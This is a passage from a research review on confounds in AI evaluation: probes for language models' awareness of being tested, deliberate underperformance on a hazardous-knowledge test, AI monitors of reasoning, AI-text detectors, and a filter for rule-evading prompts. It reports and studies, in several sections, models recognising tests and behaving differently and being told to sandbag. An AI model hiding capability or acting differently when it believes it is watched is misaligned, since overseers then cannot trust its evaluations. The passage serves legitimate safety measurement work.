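Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their preferred probe came from pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks the model whether this is a test. The two exchanges are identical except that the model answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for the two answers, then checked how strongly the activations for other prompts pointed in that direction. They compared this with three simpler ways of separating test prompts from ordinary ones:

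| Ranking by | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

The probe did much better than any of the controls. Its score is probably a little too high, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts on which they report the result. The controls cover only two aspects of format, and neither would detect a multiple-choice layout. They also noticed that the prompts their probe labelled as tests often had more structure, and that it misclassified some users' maths questions as benchmark questions.

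They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts from tests of deception. It labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as tests. The researchers took this as a warning that models may recognise many safety tests as tests. But a model can represent something without acting on it. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, then pushed its activations along the probe's direction. This restored less than 5% of the lost performance.

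*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same training pairs on 15 models and found a stronger signal in larger ones. This trend is uncertain because the researchers reported each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They also excluded the Qwen models from the main analysis, partly because those models had unusual results, and the Qwen models didn't follow the trend. For one model, the signal became much weaker when the researchers changed the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. The model's apparent awareness therefore depended partly on format, much as its answers can depend on the date in the prompt.

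#### What happened when the format changed

Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, while ordinary users write more freely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated purpose from format by using both test questions and ordinary users' prompts, each in benchmark and casual formats. A language model rewrote the ordinary users' prompts as benchmark-style questions, most visibly as multiple choice. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark.

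One probe learned only from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and users' prompts. Another learned from all four groups. The table shows how often each labelled a prompt as a test:

| Prompts | Correct label | Usual training | Training on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
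| Users' prompts | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' prompts in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions matched the format almost perfectly and didn't depend on the purpose. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' prompts in the probe's training data. Formal language doesn't explain it either, since the probe flagged almost none of the users' prompts when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the fixed layout. The exact share flagged depends on details of the rewriting. The language model had added answers to some rewritten prompts, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of those prompts until Devbunova removed the answers.

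Devbunova sees the second probe as evidence that a model's activations contain a signal of purpose, which a probe can find once format and purpose are unrelated in training. But each of the four groups has its own source or rewriting process, and the test prompts came from the same groups as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style. A fairer test would use casual prompts from a benchmark that the probe had never seen. The dialogue openings are also odd examples of test prompts, because they don't necessarily contain anything that would suggest a test to a model. The 0% in the second row may therefore be a reasonable answer, and the 94.5% is the stronger evidence against the usual probe.

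This doesn't directly refute Nguyen and colleagues. Devbunova used a much smaller Llama model and trained the probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' prompts, whereas both sides of Nguyen and colleagues' training pairs had the same format. Format could still have helped their probe on the test prompts, but nobody seems to have run that probe on Devbunova's four groups.

A model that reacts to a question's layout may have recognised a real sign of a test rather than learned a shortcut, since a person who sees four lettered options would also reasonably suspect an exam. But the tests that matter most for safety imitate ordinary work, so a probe that responds mainly to exam-like layouts will fail to detect when a model has identified one of them as a likely test. In Devbunova's study, both probes labelled every prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as ordinary use.

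#### Models that say they suspect a test

A model can also state a suspicion in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical safeguard in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor could detect a stated suspicion. But the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

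When a model writes that it suspects a test, a confound in a probe's training data can't explain the statement, because no probe was used to produce it. The format may still have caused the suspicion, and the statement alone doesn't show whether the model would have behaved differently without it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the AI developer Anthropic checks whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge rates whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little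 about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text come closest to having a true era confound, because the date is often the only guarantee that a human wrote a text. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, almost any text from the web could have been written by a language model. Developers therefore take most of their human examples from before 2022 and generate the AI examples with newer models.

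In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) studied how such a detector classifies newer human writing. Testing this on recent texts would require knowing who wrote them, so they used older texts. They trained detectors as if language models had spread right after 2010, using scientific abstracts from 2010 as human examples and AI rewrites of such abstracts as AI examples. Then they tested the detectors on human abstracts from 2010 to 2020, when almost nobody could have used such a model.

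| Human sentences counted as AI-written | 2010 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from word frequencies | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Neural network that labels single sentences | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| The same kind of network, adapted to each year | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The method in the first row estimates the share of AI-written sentences in a whole collection without labelling individual ones. For 2020, it estimated that AI had written about one in seven sentences, although the true share was practically zero.

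A likely reason is that the models that rewrote the abstracts were trained on much newer text. The AI examples then covered the same subjects as the human ones but in more modern wording, so a detector could learn that modern wording means AI. Alternatively, the detectors may simply have become less reliable on unfamiliar text. The errors on human sentences don't show which explanation is right.

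The network in the third row avoids the gap in time. It learns from AI rewrites of abstracts from the year in question and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text from the same year. Training alternates between estimating how much of the mixture is AI-written and training the network to separate the known AI text from the rest. The human text in the mixture is as recent as the text the network classifies, so recent wording is no longer a sign of AI. However, this version is worse at detecting AI-written text.

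Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adapted detector did. Nobody knows the true increase, but the estimate from Pangram, a commercial detector, was close to the adapted detector's. A large, professionally trained detector may therefore remain accurate despite the change in human writing, at least for now.

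#### Other evidence on old and new text

An older detector doesn't always flag newer writing more often. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. Their first experiment found no significant difference in how often it flagged posts from before and after the start of 2020. In the second, which used 300 words from each of about 33,000 longer posts, the detector was slightly less likely to flag newer posts. It was trained to recognise GPT-2, a model from the same year, so its human and AI examples may have been closer in time than those in the 2010 simulation.

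Other detectors seem to depend on the collection they were trained on. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on measurable properties of a text, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. One detector had an F1 score of 96.9 on the benchmark it was trained for and 67.2 on another. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are AI. If both scores were calculated for AI texts, labelling every text as AI would have scored higher than the detector on the second benchmark, at about 77, judging by the mix of AI and human texts in its validation data.

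Much of the human writing in the first benchmark is fiction from sources such as Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The AI texts come from recent models, so the human and AI texts may have been written many decades apart. Pudasaini and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this gap. The benchmarks also differ in genre and length, and the second is harder even for detectors trained on it.

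#### Changing every year to 2026

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models could judge who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas, without training them for the task. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, it cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models.

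This argument is sound if the text really is that old, but it fails if a model has since rewritten the text. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80.3% of the time overall, but only 35.4% when it argued from a date.

To test whether the dates decided the verdicts, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned one. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed on either question, no more than when the same prompt was run twice. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas, 29 of them from human to AI. So the strongest models often mentioned dates but rarely relied on them. Opus 5.5 may have done so badly when it argued from a date because it used that argument for texts that already looked human to it.

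This result doesn't conflict with the one from the 2010 simulation. Changing the years leaves the period's vocabulary, events and style in place, which are the cues a word-frequency method would use. The models also hadn't been trained, as ordinary detectors often are, on a collection in which all the human texts were old.

Slight evidence suggests that recent text may be harder even for the strongest models. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in the benchmarks (0.01%) as AI-written. It also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that appeared after all the models were released and that Pangram considered human. Some of those articles may be AI-written, and nobody can tell how many without verified recent human text.

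### What can a safety claim rest on?

Fomin's cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is evidence that his filter can separate these particular collections. This performance may also carry over to new prompts from the same channels in the same format. The leave-one-dataset-out result is better evidence of how the filter would perform on a new source, but the average isn't enough, because accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 43% to more than 99%. Neither test shows how well the filter would work against people who adapt their prompts to get past it.

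Even the more cautious result can make the filter seem more useful than it is. With each dataset left out of training in turn, and at the standard cut-off, the filter caught 71.2% of the prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. If one in 1,000 real prompts were such an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts the filter would catch about 71 of the 100 attacks and raise about 6,800 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could reasonably use it to choose prompts for a second check, but probably not to block users automatically.

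The developer can measure false alarms by running the filter on a sample of its recent traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, nearly all the alarms will be false, whatever the filter learned from old emails. Missed attacks are harder to measure because someone has to find or write realistic attacks in the same format as ordinary use.

A probe for evaluation awareness like Devbunova's first one supports the claim that a model's activations distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. A low reading from such a probe is poor evidence that the model mistook a safety test for real use. A better check is to run the same task with and without the features that make it look like a test, and compare the model's behavior.

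A false-alarm rate measured on writing from before 2022 is evidence about how a detector performs on writing from that period. A university that wants to use a detector on essays from 2026 would need to test it on recent essays that students wrote under supervision, ideally on similar subjects and of similar length.
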